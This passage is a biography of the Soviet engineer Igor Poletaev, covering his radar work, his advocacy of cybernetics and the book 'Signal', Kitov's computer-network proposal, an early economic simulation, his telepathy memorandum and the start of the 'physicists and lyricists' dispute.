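# Igor Andreevich Poletaev: Soviet military engineer, cyberneticist and mathematical modeller

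## Education, war service and radar engineering, 1915–1954

Igor Andreevich Poletaev (2 February 1915 – 20 July 1983) was a Soviet military engineer and an early advocate of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. Colleagues called his "Signal" (1958) the first original Soviet book on the subject. In 1959 his short letter to a newspaper set off a national argument about the worth of science and poetry, known as the dispute of the "physicists and lyricists". From 1961 he worked in Novosibirsk, where he modelled economies and living systems on the principle that, at any given moment, one scarce resource or slow process limits the speed of the whole system.

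Poletaev came to cybernetics from radar. Most of what historians know about his early career comes from a memoir published in 1998 by his son Andrei, a biophysicist. Andrei drew on his father's papers and his own childhood memories, and he warned readers that almost any return to history is partly myth-making. Papers can establish the dates of Poletaev's study and service, but his inventions are harder to check because the state classified them.

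### From the Dinamo works to the war

In 1930, at fifteen, Poletaev finished both a seven-year school and a music school, where he studied piano. He had already learned some German, French and English. He took a job as an electrician at the Dinamo works in Moscow, in a laboratory that tested equipment for new electric trains, and helped as a volunteer in trials of the first television systems. He also tried to become an infantry officer, but the doctors turned him down when he arrived at the medical examination with malaria and a temperature of 40.5 °C.

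In 1933 he entered the Moscow Power Engineering Institute, with some trouble because he had only seven years of schooling. The physicist Valentin Fabrikant taught him there, and he felt he owed much of his mathematics to the dean, Yan Shpilrein. He graduated in 1938 and began postgraduate work at the All-Union Electrotechnical Institute (VEI). His son mistakenly expands the abbreviation as "All-Union Energy Institute".

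Poletaev studied electrical discharge in thin mercury vapour under Boris Klyarfeld. A voltage across the vapour accelerates stray electrons, which knock more electrons out of the mercury atoms, and the vapour begins to conduct. Engineers used the effect in rectifiers, which turned alternating current into direct current for railways and factories. By the summer of 1941 Poletaev was in the last year of the course. He took his first holiday in three years to write his dissertation and look after his one-year-old daughter, but Germany invaded the Soviet Union two weeks later.

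From July 1941 to February 1945 he served in the air-defence forces around Moscow. He spent the first winter in the forest outside the city, where, according to his son, he shot an elk that fed the hungry soldiers of the battery. In the spring of 1942 an explosion near Istra left him with multiple fragment wounds. After leaving hospital he joined the 1st Guards air-defence division and became its engineer, responsible for what the army then called radio-technical detection.

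In a history of the radar institute NII-108, Mazhorov explains that by the mid-1930s the growth of military aviation had made optical, thermal and acoustic detection inadequate, and that engineers in the USSR, Germany, Britain and the United States all turned to radio. Soviet experimenters showed in 1934 and 1935 that radio detection worked. During the war the USSR also received American radar sets under the Lend-Lease aid programme and needed officers who understood them.

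In February 1945 Poletaev went to the United States with a "military-trade delegation" and took an American training course on the radar equipment. The delegation also had to plan and buy electronic equipment for Soviet industry, in a hurry and with little information. The army chose its delegates carefully. In a reference that survives in his papers, his division's political department certified that Lieutenant Poletaev, though not a party member, was loyal to the cause of Lenin and Stalin. On the mission he befriended K. N. Trofimov, later an assistant to the head of Soviet military electronics. Relations between the two countries cooled after Roosevelt's death and the end of the war, and the whole delegation went home early, with Poletaev back by November.

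He then joined the research institute of the Main Artillery Directorate (NII GAU), where his languages and American training suited him to work on captured technical documents. While there, he finished the dissertation on gas discharge that the war had interrupted, and defended it at VEI in 1948. The well-known scientist Veniamin Granovsky was one of the examiners. He moved to designing radar systems only after the defence.

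### Moving-target selection

Radar receives echoes from hills, buildings and chaff (strips of metal foil that bomber crews drop to fill an enemy's screen) as well as from aircraft. All of these show as bright marks on an ordinary display. Moving-target selection separates them by how their echoes change. Andrei Poletaev described his father's task as telling a moving aircraft from stationary interference that the aircraft itself had set up, by which he probably meant chaff.

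The physical basis is the Doppler effect. An echo from an approaching aircraft comes back at a slightly higher frequency than the radar sent out, and the shift is

f = 2v/λ

where v is the speed at which the aircraft closes on the radar and λ is the wavelength. The factor of two comes from the round trip, which shortens on the way out and again on the way back. At a wavelength of 10 cm, an aircraft closing at 210 m/s shifts the echo by 4,200 Hz. The radar's own frequency is about 3 billion Hz, and a pulse lasting a millionth of a second already spreads over roughly a million hertz. Nobody could pick out a shift of 4,200 Hz in a single echo of that kind. The solution is to compare each echo with the next.

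That requires a reference for phase, the position of a wave within its cycle. The magnetron, the valve that produced most radar pulses in the 1940s, starts each pulse at a random phase, so an echo's phase is useful only if the starting phase of its pulse is known. Each time the magnetron fires, the radar mixes a little of the outgoing pulse with the signal from a steady oscillator to lower its frequency. It uses the result to lock the phase of a second oscillator, called the coherent oscillator, which keeps running after the pulse ends. The receiver lowers the echo's frequency in the same way and compares its phase with that of the coherent oscillator, producing a voltage that depends on the difference.

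A hill's echo produces the same voltage after every pulse, while the voltage from the aircraft's echo changes. At 1,000 pulses a second, the aircraft comes 21 cm closer between one pulse and the next. Every 5 cm, half a wavelength, shifts the phase of its echo by one full cycle, so the phase shifts by 4.2 cycles between pulses. Whole cycles do not affect the voltage, so the receiver registers only the remaining 0.2 of a cycle, or 72 degrees. The set stores the output from one pulse for a thousandth of a second and subtracts it from the output of the next. This cancels the hill's echo and leaves a fluctuating signal from the aircraft that peaks at 2 sin 36°, about 1.2 times the strength of the original.

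The method misses an aircraft closing at exactly 200 m/s, because the phase moves by four whole cycles and the echo cancels like a hill's. The same happens at every multiple of 50 m/s. Chaff is also a problem because it drifts. Foil blown towards the radar at 10 m/s moves the phase by 72 degrees, just as the aircraft does. An engineer can adjust the reference to follow the wind so that the foil cancels, but at 1,000 pulses a second the aircraft would disappear too. It would still be visible at 1,100 pulses a second, so designers often vary the pulse rate.

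Andrei Poletaev wrote that his father proposed and put into practice "the principle of coherent heterodyning", the comparison with a coherent oscillator. He cites secret inventor's certificates and prizes, and adds that by the early 1950s his father had been offered a place to study for the higher doctorate. This is good evidence that Poletaev did valued work on the problem, but not that he was the first to solve it. Engineers at the MIT Radiation Laboratory, the centre of American wartime radar research, had developed receivers with a coherent oscillator and pulse-to-pulse subtraction during the war, and the laboratory described them in a radar engineering textbook in 1947. German engineers had also fitted their Würzburg radars with a Doppler attachment after British bombers began dropping foil over Hamburg in 1943.

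Poletaev had spent months on an American radar course and then worked on captured documents, so he could have learned the idea from either, but no evidence shows that he did. He may have arrived at it independently, or he may have devised a particular Soviet circuit for a known principle, which would also have qualified for a certificate. His son's account is weak evidence on the technical side, because the son learned only later what the work had been. The son also lists the transverse Doppler effect as an alternative basis for it, though at aircraft speeds that effect is far too weak for any radar to use. Until someone publishes the certificates, the safest description is that Poletaev built an early Soviet version of a technique that others had already developed abroad.

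### Feedback and information

In the early 1950s Poletaev turned from individual radars to air defence as a whole. He studied how best to divide limited resources among many "clients" in the sky, and how automatic systems aimed anti-aircraft guns. His son, then a child, began to hear new names at home, including those of the American mathematicians Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon.

Wiener had started with nearly the same problem. During the war he worked on predicting where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it, and that work contributed to his book *Cybernetics* (1948). In it he argued that animals and machines control themselves in fundamentally the same way, and that the same mathematics can describe both.

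The argument centres on feedback, the use of a system's output to correct its further action. A gun-laying radar measures the angle between its aerial's direction and that of the aircraft, and a motor turns the aerial to reduce that angle. The remaining error determines the next movement. If the motor responds too strongly or too late, the aerial overshoots, swings back, overshoots again and may never settle. Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth saw the same fault in patients with an injured cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they reach for a glass. The body also regulates its temperature through feedback.

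Information is what travels round such a loop. The value of a telegram has nothing to do with the energy in the wire, and Shannon, also in 1948, measured a message by the uncertainty it removes. If an aircraft may come from any of eight sectors with equal probability, a report that names the sector carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Where the probabilities p differ, the average is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If half of all aircraft come from one sector and the rest are divided evenly among the other seven, the report carries about 2.4 bits, because the listener could already have made a fair guess. The formula does not depend on meaning, so it applies equally to nerve impulses and radar echoes.

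Wiener extended the comparison to society, which he thought also holds together through its means of acquiring, storing and passing on information. But he doubted that the social sciences could supply data reliable enough for his methods. His Soviet critics attacked him for both the comparison and the doubt.

### The Soviet campaign, 1950–1954

The attacks on cybernetics began in May 1950, when the journalist Boris Agapov ridiculed American excitement over "thinking machines" in *Literaturnaya gazeta*, a leading literary paper. He drew on an issue of *Time* with a computer in military uniform on its cover. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, records that Soviet research libraries afterwards took Wiener's book out of regular circulation, and that hostile articles with titles such as "Cybernetics—an American Pseudoscience" followed over the next few years.

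An author who signed himself "Materialist" made the fullest case against cybernetics, in the philosophy journal *Voprosy filosofii* in 1953. He praised computers for their speed and their use in Soviet construction, but objected to treating the brain as one. Soviet Marxists held that mechanical, living and social processes each have their own laws, which cannot be reduced to those of a simpler level. A British anatomist had compared the brain's 15 billion cells with the 23,000 valves of the largest computer, as if they differed only in quantity. "Materialist" considered this a return to the eighteenth-century doctrine of man as a machine. The comparison also competed with Ivan Pavlov's officially backed theory of reflexes. Wiener had warned that automation might leave people of average ability with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for, and "Materialist" presented this warning as a capitalist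 dream of production without workers.

In January 1954, ten months after Stalin's death, a new edition of the *Concise Philosophical Dictionary* went to press in 1.5 million copies. Its entry on cybernetics began with the words "reactionary pseudoscience" and accused the subject's supporters of serving those who wanted a new world war.

Philosophy may have played little part in the campaign. Peters concludes that its motive was overwhelmingly anti-American and had little to do with the content of cybernetics. The evidence supports him. Propaganda officials wanted more attacks on American culture, editors needed targets, and of the roughly ten articles, only the one by "Materialist" quoted Wiener's book directly. Peters found no direct evidence that Stalin took part, although he supposes that Stalin disliked cybernetics as he disliked other "imperialist" sciences. Yuri Zhdanov, who headed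 the party's science department, said that, as he remembered it, Stalin never opposed cybernetics. Scientists interested in the subject still had reason to be careful, because they had watched the biologist Trofim Lysenko and his allies use similar language to drive classical genetics out of Soviet institutes.

Meanwhile, the armed forces needed computers and automatic gun control, regardless of what the philosophers thought of Wiener. Secret military libraries apparently kept his book, according to Peters, and the military computing specialist Anatoly Kitov found it in the closed library of a design bureau. Andrei Poletaev recalled that foreign technical literature reached the military institutes through separate channels, and that anyone with clearance and enough curiosity could follow it. An officer at NII GAU could therefore read about cybernetics at work in 1954, but it was difficult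 to discuss it with anyone outside.

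## Entry into cybernetics and the writing of "Signal", 1954–1958

According to Modest Haase-Rapoport, Poletaev read Wiener's *Cybernetics* in a copy that belonged to Isaak Bruk, the designer of two early Soviet computers. Haase-Rapoport lectured on cybernetics with Poletaev in 1954 and later wrote a history of its beginnings in the USSR. *Очерки истории информатики в России* ("Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia"; Pospelov and Fet, 1998) includes that history, Andrei Poletaev's memoir, and many minutes, letters and drafts from private archives. Most of the contributors had campaigned for cybernetics themselves, so the dated papers are the best check on their memories.

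### From one gun to many

Soviet anti-aircraft gunners faced the same prediction problem that Wiener had worked on during the war. If an aircraft flies at 150 m/s and the shell takes 10 seconds to reach it, the gunner has to aim 1,500 metres ahead. But by then the aircraft may be nearer or farther away, which changes the shell's flight time and so the distance to aim ahead. Soviet fire-control devices calculated the flight time and this distance together, first with gears and cams and later with electrical circuits, and updated the answer as the target moved. Haase-Rapoport thought this work led engineers towards cybernetics once they had to control whole groups of guns and instruments.

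Poletaev also had to work out how many guns should fire at each aircraft. Suppose that three batteries face two approaching bombers, one threatening 3 units of damage and the other 1, and that each battery destroys its target half the time. The first battery to fire at the more dangerous bomber prevents 1.5 units of damage on average. A second adds only 0.75, because half the time the bomber is already down, and a third adds 0.375. A battery that fires at the lesser bomber prevents 0.5. The best plan is to fire two batteries at the more dangerous bomber and one at the other, which prevents 2.75 units, compared with about 2.63 if all three fire at the more dangerous one.

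Nobody can compare the plans by hand in time when there are dozens of aircraft and each battery can reach only some of them. Andrei Poletaev recalled that one of his father's first military uses of a computer was linear programming for air defence. This method finds the best way to divide limited means when gains and costs are proportional to the amounts used. The example above fits it if the planner treats the first, second and third battery on each target as separate options, each with a fixed gain. Linear programming is part of operations research, which uses mathematics to choose how to deploy limited means and grew out of British and American work during the war.

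### Lyapunov's circle

In the second half of 1954, a discussion group at a Moscow research institute assigned talks on cybernetics to Poletaev, Haase-Rapoport and Anatoly Kitov. Such groups met all over the country to discuss the philosophy of science, so the three men had a legitimate place to defend a subject that the philosophers had condemned. Kitov wrote up his talk and showed it to the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov, and it became the basis of an article he wrote with them.

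Lyapunov had made his name in set theory and served in the artillery during the war. In 1952–53 he taught what Haase-Rapoport describes as the first separate programming course in the USSR. He and his co-authors took the article to *Voprosy filosofii*, the journal that had printed the attack by "Materialist". According to Pospelov's chapter in the collection, the editors did not object and asked only for the permission of the party's Central Committee. Officials there thought the article timely but wanted to see support among scientists first. Kitov and Lyapunov therefore gave talks at institutes and universities, joined by Poletaev and other colleagues. The journal published the article, "The Main Features of Cybernetics", in 1955. The same year, the publishers of the *Concise Philosophical Dictionary* dropped the hostile entry from an extra printing.

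Lyapunov also opened a seminar at Moscow University in the 1954–55 academic year. It met on Friday evenings, usually twice a month, and drew biologists, engineers, linguists and writers as well as mathematicians. Speakers had an hour at most, and the rest of the evening went to questions. Unfinished arguments continued at the next meeting. Haase-Rapoport counted 121 sessions over ten years.

Poletaev first appears in his list on 20 February 1956, with a talk on whether electronic circuits could model transmarginal inhibition. Pavlov used this term for the way an animal's response grows with a stimulus up to a limit and then weakens if the stimulus becomes too strong. An overloaded amplifier's output levels off instead of weakening, so a circuit that imitates the animal needs an addition, such as a second path that suppresses the output once the input passes a threshold. The topic was also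 politically useful, because "Materialist" had used Pavlov against cybernetics, while the seminar, which spent eight sessions on conditioned reflexes, treated his findings as material for cybernetics.

The organisers planned their work at Lyapunov's flat, over tea and sausage sandwiches. Pospelov and Fet print the notes that the mathematician Vladimir Uspensky took there on 17 February 1957, with twenty people present. Nikolai Zhinkin spoke about the mechanisms of speech, and Lev Chlenov asked whether aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, could be modelled. Poletaev remarked that people speak as they hear, with constant feedback. The physiologist Viktor Gurfinkel added that a stutterer who has noise played into his ears stops stuttering. The noise drowns out the speaker's own voice and so interrupts the feedback Poletaev described, which suggests that part of the fault may lie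 in how the speaker uses what he hears, and not in the muscles of speech. At the same meeting Lyapunov proposed that he, Poletaev and Kitov draft an appeal to the leadership of the Academy of Sciences.

Poletaev liked to learn directly from specialists. Visitors to his home included the geneticist Aleksandr Malinovsky and Aleksandr Presman, who studied the effects of electromagnetic fields on living things. In August 1957 he spoke to the Moscow physiologists, whose chairman, Pyotr Anokhin, had described feedback in the nervous system before the war.

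### Berg, Trofimov and the unspoken word

Poletaev also had a link to the top of the defence ministry through Konstantin Trofimov, a friend from the American mission who had become an assistant to Admiral Aksel Berg. Berg, a radio engineer, was deputy minister of defence for radio-electronics from 1953 to 1957. Poletaev's son Andrei wrote that many meetings with Berg produced an unwritten decision to develop cybernetics without using the word. Poletaev was also guarded about cybernetics at home. When Andrei asked what it was, his father joked, and once handed him a magazine article that ridiculed it, with cartoons of ugly Americans.

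The first public result was a translation of a textbook on operations research methods by Philip Morse and George Kimball, who had worked in the field for the US Navy during the war. Poletaev and Trofimov translated it, and Sovetskoe Radio published it in 1956 as *Methods of Operations Research*. Poletaev presented the book to Lyapunov's seminar that September. His son names Berg as the chief editor, but Haase-Rapoport's bibliography lists A. F. Gorokhov. The bibliography is more likely to be right about a title page, and Berg's role was probably to get the project started, as Haase-Rapoport says.

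Andrei Poletaev calls it the first book in Russian on cybernetics. That is doubtful, because members of the seminar published a translation of *Automata Studies*, a collection edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, in the same year. Avoiding the word "cybernetics" made sense in 1954, but by the time the translation came out, the country's leading philosophy journal had already printed the word in a title. Avoiding it may still have been wise in a ministry, or may simply have become a habit.

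### "Signal"

Berg then suggested that Poletaev write a popular introduction to the basic concepts of cybernetics. Poletaev worked full-time at a military institute, so he wrote at weekends, on leave and in the Main Military Hospital while being treated for a stomach ulcer he had developed during the war. He also wrote a comic guide for malingerers there, which circulated in typescript.

By 22 February 1957 Poletaev had enough of the second part to present it to Lyapunov's seminar. The book had to explain nerves to engineers and circuits to biologists, so this was a useful chance to hear expert objections before publication. Sovetskoe Radio published the 404-page book in 1958, and the seminar discussed it again on 17 October.

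The title names the idea that connects those fields. A signal's pattern matters, as in a telegram, and its energy hardly does. The radar echo from a distant aircraft may carry a million-millionth of a watt, yet it can swing a gun weighing several tonnes, because it only controls how the motors use power from another source. A nerve impulse controls a muscle in a similar way. Poletaev later made this disproportion between cause and effect his test for whether a physical process counts as control, which brought him into dispute with Lyapunov.

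Andrei Poletaev also saw caution in the title, and compared it to the proverb about not mentioning rope in the house of a hanged man. But caution can hardly have been the main reason for the title by 1958, because the subtitle was "On Some Concepts of Cybernetics" and the same publisher issued Wiener's book under its own title that year.

The accounts by Andrei Poletaev and Haase-Rapoport cover how the book came about and what colleagues thought of it, but not its position on whether machines can think, surpass people or escape their control. His closest colleagues did discuss machine intelligence. In a lecture in June 1954, Lyapunov described a machine that runs the lifts in a tall building and another, then hypothetical, that proves theorems in plane geometry. He argued that both might look intelligent, but that the creative work was the programmer's. In their 1955 article, Sobolev, Kitov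 and Lyapunov wrote that computers could reproduce logical processes similar to the formation of conditioned reflexes, but that human thought remained qualitatively different. Claiming this difference was also the standard defence against a charge of mechanism, so it is hard to tell how firmly they believed it.

Lyapunov's argument is weakest where a machine works out its own method. Poletaev evidently took that possibility seriously by 1961, when he listed research topics for a planned institute. He included deciding which problem to solve and composing algorithms from observed data among the hardest problems to program. It is uncertain whether he already thought in 1958 that a machine might one day perform such tasks.

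According to his son Andrei, Poletaev learned Czech solely to read Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) in the original, and thought it largely prophetic. The play introduced the word "robot". In it, a factory makes artificial workers so cheaply that people stop working and then stop having children, and the robots rise up and kill everyone but one man. Andrei does not explain which part his father found prophetic. It could have been the revolt, but as an engineer who worked on automation, Poletaev may have been thinking of the idleness that comes before it.

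A publisher in East Berlin issued a German translation of "Signal" in 1962. Decades later, the mathematician Albert Molchanov, Poletaev's friend and colleague, still considered the book a useful introduction to the main problems of cybernetics. It was also well timed. In 1958 the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* carried a favourable article on cybernetics by the eminent mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, and readers who wanted more than an article had few other books to turn to.

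### Was it the first?

In their preface, Pospelov and Fet call "Signal" the first original Russian monograph on cybernetics. Andrei Poletaev describes it slightly more narrowly, as the first Soviet book to treat the subject openly.

The article by Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov came three years before "Signal" and did more to make cybernetics respectable, but it was only an article. Kitov's book *Electronic Digital Computers* (1956) is a stronger rival. In an essay in Cosmonaut's *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022), Yury Revich calls Kitov the "father of Soviet cybernetics" and considers that book alone enough to justify his fame. In the sixth chapter of the book, *Неарифметические применения электронных цифровых машин* ("Non-Arithmetic Applications of Electronic Digital Machines"), Kitov argued that calculation is only one kind of mental work, and that machines can do any work for which someone can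 supply an algorithm, a set of unambiguous rules. Kitov published this cybernetic argument two years before "Signal", but it takes up only one part of a book about computers.

The Russian edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics* also came out in 1958, after its publishers had cut every passage that could be read as criticism of the Soviet system, but it was a translation and so does not affect a claim about original works. The other Soviet popular books on Haase-Rapoport's list date from 1959 or later. The claim that *Signal* came first therefore holds if it means the first full-length Soviet book about cybernetics as a whole. It does not make Poletaev the founder of Soviet cybernetics, a title his colleagues usually gave to Lyapunov.

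### A plan for an institute

Recognition led to committee work for Poletaev, who in early 1959 served on the commission, under Berg, that drew up a national research plan for cybernetics. That April the Academy prepared to set up a council to coordinate the work, with Berg as head and Lyapunov as one of his deputies. Lyapunov and others also wanted an institute. Twelve specialists met to discuss it on 25 June 1960 and spent much of the meeting on its name and on whether semiotics, the study of sign systems, belonged to cybernetics. Poletaev thought the name unimportant. He wanted to identify the problems first, then find people who could solve them, and only then build an organisation. The mathematician Akiva Yaglom disagreed and wanted to begin with good people and the problems they already had.

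Poletaev returned to the point a year later, in written comments on Lyapunov's draft research plan. Lyapunov had sorted the work largely by discipline, with headings for mathematics, semiotics, biology, economics and engineering. In his reply, dated 29 June 1961, Poletaev wrote that he had no objection to the plan as a whole and that it covered all the main problems. But he wanted it to show what the theory was for, and he regrouped nearly everything under four long-term themes:

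- control and planning of the national economy;
- control of the armed forces and defence;
- control processes in living nature;
- new devices for transmitting and processing information.

Scientists would belong to departments by speciality but work on the themes in mixed teams. The second theme, defence, was the largest addition to Lyapunov's draft, which had no section on it. Poletaev referred often in it to the first theme, because he expected the same mathematics to serve both. One shared topic was the value of information. If a bomber is equally likely to take either of two routes, and the defenders can guard only one, a reliable report of its route doubles their chance of meeting it. The report is worth that gain to the defenders, and camouflage or jamming that makes it useless is worth the same to the attacker. A planner can use the same reasoning to decide how much to spend on collecting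 statistics from factories.

Under the fourth theme Poletaev proposed to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by majority vote. Suppose three identical circuits each give a wrong answer once in 100 operations, independently of one another. If the machine accepts the answer that at least two of them give, it goes wrong only when two or more fail together, with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

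or about three times in 10,000, as long as the circuit that counts the votes works. Other items were more speculative. Poletaev wanted to turn the application of labour and civil law into algorithms, and to investigate living tissue as a component of technical control systems.

His reorganisation seems to have had little effect. Pospelov and Fet print an undated staffing plan, with additions in Lyapunov's handwriting, that keeps the departments organised by discipline and has no post for Poletaev. In September 1961 the Academy planned to locate the institute in Noginsk, near Moscow, with 300 staff, but it never opened. By then Sobolev had offered Poletaev work in Novosibirsk, and Poletaev moved there that autumn.

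## Proposals to the military and the "physicists and lyricists" letter, 1959–1961

### "Military Cybernetics"

After "Signal", Poletaev agreed to write a second book for the same publisher, to be called "Military Cybernetics". He drew up a detailed plan and signed a contract, then pulled out. According to his son Andrei, he said that he could not write what needed to be written, and that what he could write was uninteresting.

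Between 1956 and 1960, Poletaev and the mathematician Nikolai Buslenko developed a general method for simulating military control systems, according to a short tribute by Anatoly Kitov, who had founded the Defence Ministry's first computing centre. They ran their simulations on the Strela, the first Soviet computer to go into serial production. The tribute appears in *Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov* (2021), a centenary volume that Valery Shilov edited with Kitov's son Vladimir.

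A simulation of this kind can model an air raid step by step. Each time a battery fires, the computer generates a random number to decide whether it hits. If the bombers get through in 200 of 1,000 runs, the planner can estimate their chance of getting through at 20 per cent, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. But the accuracy of this estimate depends on the figures for the radars and guns, which were too secret to appear in an open book.

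Kitov also counted Poletaev among the first in the country to apply game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does, to military problems. In a simple example, an enemy bomber can attack either a factory worth 3 units or a depot worth 1, and the defenders can protect only one of them. If they always guard the factory, the enemy bombs the depot and they lose 1. If they choose at random, guarding the factory three-quarters of the time, they lose 0.75 on average, whichever target the enemy picks.

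Poletaev could have published examples like this one, but an officer would have learned little from them about real defences. Andrei also says that his father was already losing interest in purely technical problems and turning to larger systems, especially economies. That probably made the contract easier to give up.

### A network for the economy and the army

The most ambitious plan Poletaev supported in these years was Kitov's. On 7 January 1959 Kitov, by then the computing centre's deputy head for research, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing to manage the whole economy with computers. He complained that cuts in administrative staff were largely fictitious, because offices abolished vacant posts or found similar jobs for the people they dismissed. He wanted to install computers in the largest enterprises and government offices, link them in groups, and finally join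 the groups into one national system. He expected officials to resist, so he asked for a new agency with the power to overrule them.

Kitov set out the tasks for such a network in articles with Aksel Berg and Aleksei Lyapunov. One was to calculate how much each industry had to produce to supply the others. Suppose that a tonne of steel takes 0.8 tonnes of coal, and a tonne of coal takes 0.05 tonnes of steel for rails and pit props. To give builders 100 extra tonnes of steel, the planner has to order 83.3 tonnes of coal and 104.2 tonnes of steel, because the mines will use 4.2 tonnes of the steel. With thousands of products, every change to one target alters many others, and clerks cannot recalculate the plan in time. At first couriers would carry the figures to the computing centres, and later automatic lines would transmit them.

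A commission under Berg approved the January letter. The government ordered more computers but ignored the national network. In the autumn Kitov wrote to Khrushchev again and enclosed a 200-page project, known as the "Red Book", in which the armed forces and the economy would share one network. Military crews would run the centres, which would do mainly economic work in peacetime and switch entirely to defence in an emergency. The country had few computers, and sharing them would avoid the need to build two systems. But a war would force planners to reorganise the economy just as the army took their machines away. The "Red Book" is still secret, so it is unclear how Kitov meant to deal with this. The January letter describes a system for administrators, which is narrower than the Soviet Internet, ahead of the American one, that some of his admirers credit him with proposing.

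Kitov had also criticised the Defence Ministry for being slow to adopt computers, and the party's Central Committee sent his project to that ministry for review. Vladimir Isaev, who ran a laboratory at the computing centre, attended the hearings and described them in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov*. The commission had about thirty members, and its chairman, Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky, never came. Nobody was allowed to read the report, and speakers attacked fragments of it. Kitov recalled that the officers refused to let the army do any civilian work. They had some reason to worry about mixing secret and civilian tasks on the same machines, but Kitov thought many officials simply feared for their jobs. In the summer of 1960 he lost his post and his party membership. The army's Main Political Directorate, which supervised the forces on the party's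 behalf, then barred him from command positions, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Full biography of Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov*.

Andrei Poletaev tells the story differently. He attributes the network to several people working between 1959 and 1961, including his father, Kitov, Buslenko and the mathematician Lazar Lyusternik. In his version, a group of young colonels presented it to an army general in a huge office at the Main Political Directorate. The general grimaced, tossed the document aside and asked where in their machine he could find the leading role of the party.

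The editors of the Kitov volume reject the claim of joint authorship, and so does Isaev, who wrote that Kitov alone signed the project and alone suffered for it. Isaev admired Kitov and had reason to defend his reputation, but he was present, while Andrei was retelling what he had heard. Kitov recalled that Poletaev, together with Lyapunov, Buslenko and Lyusternik, spoke up for the plan at various meetings and signed "the corresponding document", although a serving officer risked serious trouble by doing so. If Isaev is right that only Kitov signed the "Red Book", this document was probably a separate statement of support. Poletaev therefore openly supported the project but probably did not co-author it.

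The general's question is more credible than the list of authors. Isaev also reports that the commission accused Kitov of leaving no place for the party's ruling role, and the general's rank fits Filipp Golikov, who headed the directorate at the time. But no other witness describes the scene in the office, which may have been a separate meeting or a family version of the commission's hearings. The question was absurdly worded, but Kitov's plan did conflict with the party's interests. A. V. Kuteinikov and Shilov point out in the Kitov volume that an agency with the powers he wanted would have pushed party bodies aside at every level.

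### The model that resold its own goods

Poletaev and his colleagues had meanwhile begun to model economies on the weak computers they had. Some of the models oscillated, as feedback loops can when a correction comes too late.

Another model included resources, the activities that processed them and the prices of the products, but set no limits on the prices. After a few cycles of production it stopped making anything and only resold its products within itself. Andrei remembered that its authors were delighted, and that Modest Haase-Rapoport said the model had begun to "bluff".

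Andrei does not give the equations, but a simple example shows how it could have happened. Suppose that a factory turns materials worth 80 roubles into goods worth 100, and so earns 20 roubles in each production cycle. In the same time, the goods can be resold ten times inside the model, each time for 10 per cent more. They now cost 259 roubles, a paper profit of 159, although no more goods have been made. A program that selects the most profitable activity will shut the factory. A price limit of 110 roubles would cut the profit from resale to 10 and make production the better choice again.

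Writing in the 1990s, Andrei remarked that later generations had made no use of the lesson, evidently with the Russian economy of that decade in mind. The experiment is weak evidence about real markets, where a buyer can refuse to pay. It was more relevant to Kitov's network, because Kitov, Berg and Lyapunov wanted computers to help set prices for the whole country, and a mistake in the rules would have affected real factories.

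### Telepathy and the "Nautilus"

In March 1960 Poletaev asked the Defence Ministry to fund research on telepathy. On 21 March he and two Leningrad physiologists, Leonid Vasiliev and Pavel Gulyaev, signed a seven-page memorandum, and on 27 March he sent his own report to the minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky. He had also raised the matter in 1958, but that led only to meetings.

His argument was about submarines, which are hard to reach by radio because seawater conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves. At 20 kHz, a frequency that navies use to reach submarines, a wave loses 63 per cent of its strength every 1.8 metres, and at 1 MHz it loses as much every 25 centimetres. Ordinary radio therefore cannot reach a deeply submerged crew. Poletaev warned that the Americans might be finding another way to reach their crews, and that the Soviet Union should not fall behind.

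He had read in the French press that the US Navy had tested telepathy aboard its nuclear submarine "Nautilus". Jacques Bergier published the story in *Constellation* in December 1959, and Gérald Messadié followed in *Science et Vie* in February 1960. A man on shore supposedly concentrated on cards, each bearing one of five symbols, while a man on the submarine guessed them and was right about 70 per cent of the time. Chance alone would give an average of 20 per cent. The probability of guessing 18 or more cards correctly in a pack of 25 by chance is about one in 34 million, so a properly conducted test with such a result would have been powerful evidence.

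But the test almost certainly never took place. The US Navy denied it, and in July 1959, when the experiment had supposedly begun, the "Nautilus" was in a shipyard in Maine for an overhaul that lasted until August 1960. Andrei Poletaev mentions a rumour that the story was an April Fool's joke and refutes it with the dates of the two articles, but those dates do not show that the test happened.

Malinovsky's staff intercepted the report. Medical officers questioned Poletaev cautiously, apparently to find out whether he had schizophrenia, before they let him see the people who could decide. Officials then agreed to set up a laboratory at Leningrad University under Vasiliev, who before the war had studied "mental suggestion", an effect that no one has shown to exist. In some experiments he had tried to influence hypnotised people through metal screens. He reported that the screens made no difference,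 which counted against radio waves as the carrier and left him without any known mechanism.

One of the laboratory's first tasks was to review earlier Soviet research, and Vasiliev published the results as *Experimental Studies of Mental Suggestion* in 1962. Andrei thought that the book encouraged similar work in the United States, so each side took the other's interest as a reason to continue. His father had helped to start this without checking whether the original story was true. A small trial was still defensible, because it cost little and telepathy would have had enormous military value if it worked. The ministry may have accepted telepathy research in the same year that it rejected the computer network because a laboratory in Leningrad cost little and threatened nobody's position.

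### "In Defence of Yuri"

On 2 September 1959 the youth newspaper *Komsomolskaya pravda* printed an article by the novelist Ilya Ehrenburg about a letter from a young woman, "Nina". Her boyfriend Yuri, an engineer, avoided concerts and exhibitions and laughed at her enthusiasm for art. Ehrenburg took her side and compared Yuri's soul to virgin land that needed ploughing. He thought that people's emotional life had to keep pace with their technical knowledge and that art helped them to understand one another, but he was not attacking science.

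Poletaev came across the article by chance in a newspaper he had taken home for its report on a refrigerator that gave out more energy as heat than it used as electricity. The reporter called this a miracle, but such a machine also moves heat from its surroundings. Poletaev typed a correction and, with time to spare that evening, added half a page about Yuri. He wrote that the age demanded the whole person and left no time to sigh over Bach and the poet Aleksandr Blok, and that both were out of date. He signed himself "engineer".

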